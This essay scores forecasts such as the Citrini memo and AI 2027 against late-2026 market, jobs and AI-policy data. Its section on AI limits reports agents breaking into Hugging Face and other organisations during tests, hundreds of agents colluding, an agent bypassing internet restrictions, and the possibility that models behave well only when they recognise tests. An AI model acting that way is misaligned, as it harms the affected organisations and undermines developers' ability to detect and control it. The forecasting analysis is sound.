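Citrini Research's memo is full of invented headlines with dates and figures, which makes it unusually easy to check. The dates on several of these headlines passed in October 2026.

| In the memo | What happened |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 | About 7,728 in late October |
| ServiceNow's shares fall 18% after its results | Down 18% the same evening and 27% by the next day's close |
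| US job openings fall below 5.5 million | 7.74 million |
| Openings are down 15% on the year | Up about 8% |
| About 1.7 unemployed people for each opening | About 0.9 |

The index level in 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) is close enough to fit the loose claim that it "flirted with 8000". A rising stock market would fit almost any scenario in which companies profit from AI, so this match is little evidence for the crisis that follows in the scenario.

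The ServiceNow result appears to support the memo strongly. Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026) reported the 18% fall, and EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Shares Fall 26.95% as Hagens Berman Probes cRPO Disclosures* (2026) gave the closing figure. *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the shares had lost 38% by mid-November.

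In the memo, ServiceNow's shares fall because customers cancel licences after layoffs. But ServiceNow (2026) reported subscription revenue up 21% on the year, and about 23% more customers with contracts worth over $5 million a year. Investors were disappointed by lower earnings than expected after an expensive acquisition, and by a forecast that revenue already under contract for the next 12 months would grow by 18.5%, when analysts expected 19%. The company's finance chief attributed part of the slowdown to customers who had renewed early.

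UA.News' *ServiceNow shares fall 24% after quarterly report* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that investors worried AI would undermine how software companies earn money. Some of them had presumably read the memo, which may have made them quicker to sell. So there is evidence that people feared the memo's mechanism, but hardly any that it was operating. The results don't rule it out either. finanzen.at's *ServiceNow Guides to Slower Backlog Growth* (2026) notes that the company doesn't separate its own growth from growth through acquisitions, so sales to existing customers could be weaker than they look. The headline figures don't include the memo's measure, growth in net new contract value.

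The job market allows a clearer check. *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that October's openings were the highest since May 2024, and *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (EdexLive, 2026) puts the rise over the year at 569,000. The memo leaves unclear whether its headline refers to October's data or to data published in October. The headline is wrong on either reading, because even the lowest month of the recent decline, March 2026, had 6.9 million openings, according to *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

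In the memo, job advertisements in software, finance and consulting fall sharply during November and December, a claim it is too early to check fully. In October, finance was moving the other way, with 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance than in September. Software is closer to what the memo describes. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that software listings rose 15% while the employment of young developers fell by about 20%. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) reports that demand for engineers had stalled by November. In the information sector, 2.7% of workers lost their jobs in October, the highest rate on record apart from the start of the pandemic. But layoffs across the whole economy were at their lowest in more than two years, so the information sector's losses alone don't show that the crisis had begun.

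Unemployment is a worse indicator here than it seems. It fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) explains that retirements and the crackdown on immigration have shrunk the workforce, so the economy needs at most 40,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment from rising. First-time claims for unemployment benefit, which had dropped to a 57-year low, are better evidence against mass layoffs, but they don't count people who never got a first job, and young Americans have struggled to find one. The monthly job figures are also revised after publication. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the counts for the two previous months.

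The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI. That doesn't count against the memo, in which output also booms in 2026, but the kind of growth matters more. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that spending on data-centre construction nearly doubled in a year, to an annual rate of $105 billion. From January to October, factories added 101,000 jobs and builders added 95,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Citadel Securities expected this replacement spending, which the memo largely ignores.

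Together, the October figures are strong evidence against the memo's timetable but weaker evidence against its mechanism, which could still start later. In the memo, a recession follows by the second quarter of 2027, and weekly benefit claims reach 487,000 in the third. A recession alone would be weak evidence for the mechanism, because higher interest rates or the war with Iran could also cause one. It would be stronger evidence if the overwhelming majority of new claims came from office workers, as they do in the memo, because few other causes would be expected to produce that pattern.

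### Did AI stay within its limits?

Several AI systems broke into organisations or got round restrictions in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although each was supposed to work alone. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

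These events therefore count against any scenario in which developers' safeguards simply work. Loss of control to AI requires much more than failed safeguards, since people could still intervene in these cases.

The incidents also fit two explanations. An AI may pursue a test score too single-mindedly, or it may have lasting aims of its own, like Agent-4 in AI 2027. METR's finding that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored fits the first explanation at least as well as the second. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of eventual loss of control, and that break-ins like these had a 95% chance of happening if loss of control is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. The incidents then raise the reader's estimate of loss of control from 20% to only 23%.

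How long developers take to notice what their own agents have done would be a better indicator. The attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Loss of control becomes more likely if that delay grows in later incidents or agents begin to hide their actions from investigators, and less likely if developers catch the next attempt within minutes.

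A year without incidents would be harder to interpret than one in which an incident showed that a safeguard had failed. It wouldn't show that an AI is aligned, since the AI might be behaving well only because it recognises the tests. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* pointed out that it can grade benchmarks and revenue, but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

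### Did anyone slow down?

In AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain keeps going because a rival is only two months behind. The real companies had even smaller leads in 2026 and still paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After the September incident, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

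These decisions disprove the crudest version of the racing assumption, that competition makes any pause impossible. They are weaker evidence against racing in general, because a company in a race would also stop briefly to repair a fault that could drive away customers or bring in regulators. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large training run.

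A pause that lets a rival get ahead would be stronger evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) describes the nearest case so far. OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks. Two days after the Reuters report, Google announced a new leading model of its own.

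Governments have done less. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Companies might sign such an accord as a first step towards real oversight or to avoid it, so the signing is weak evidence of either. An auditor delaying a profitable release would be strong evidence of real oversight. The talks on AI that the United States and China agreed to hold in September are also weak evidence, because AI 2040's Plan A needs inspectors inside both countries' data centres, and talks can go on for years without leading to inspections.

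The November elections also changed one of the Citrini memo's conditions. The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, mainly because of the cost of living. A Republican president and a Democratic Congress could block each other's bills, as the memo assumes, or the new majority could pass help for displaced workers that its predecessor would have refused. Nobody can tell which will happen until many people lose their jobs to AI.

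### What a good record can confirm

The two endings of AI 2027, extinction and a well-managed future, share the same history until a committee votes in October 2027. Even if all its predictions for 2025 and 2026 came true, that would not favour either ending. Suppose a reader gives the shared history a 10% chance and considers the two endings equally likely after it, so each has a 5% chance by this route. If two years of accurate predictions raise the 10% to 30%, each ending rises to 15%, and slower futures become less likely.

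Scorecards should therefore keep the claims apart. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades another forecast of very fast AI progress, marks as wrong the claim that secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead. It leaves AI that can do a researcher's job by 2027 open and lists superintelligence in the 2030s as pending. In the same way, the assumptions discussed here stood as follows in early December 2026:

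| Assumption | Status | What would test it next |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances as fast as in AI 2027 | Too fast for 2025 | The grade for 2026 |
| AI causes a collapse in job openings by October 2026 | Wrong | Nothing; the date has passed |
| AI layoffs cause a recession by mid-2027 | Pending | Benefit claims by occupation |
| AI stays within its developers' limits | Wrong for several systems | How quickly developers notice and stop the next breach |
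| People can't take control back from AI | Untested | An AI that resists a serious attempt to shut it down |
| Competition prevents any pause | Wrong | A long pause while a rival moves ahead |
| Those who control the strongest AI give up power when told to | Untested | A court or parliament overruling them on something they care about |
| Governments replace wages lost to AI | Untested | A funded law, once large numbers of people need it |
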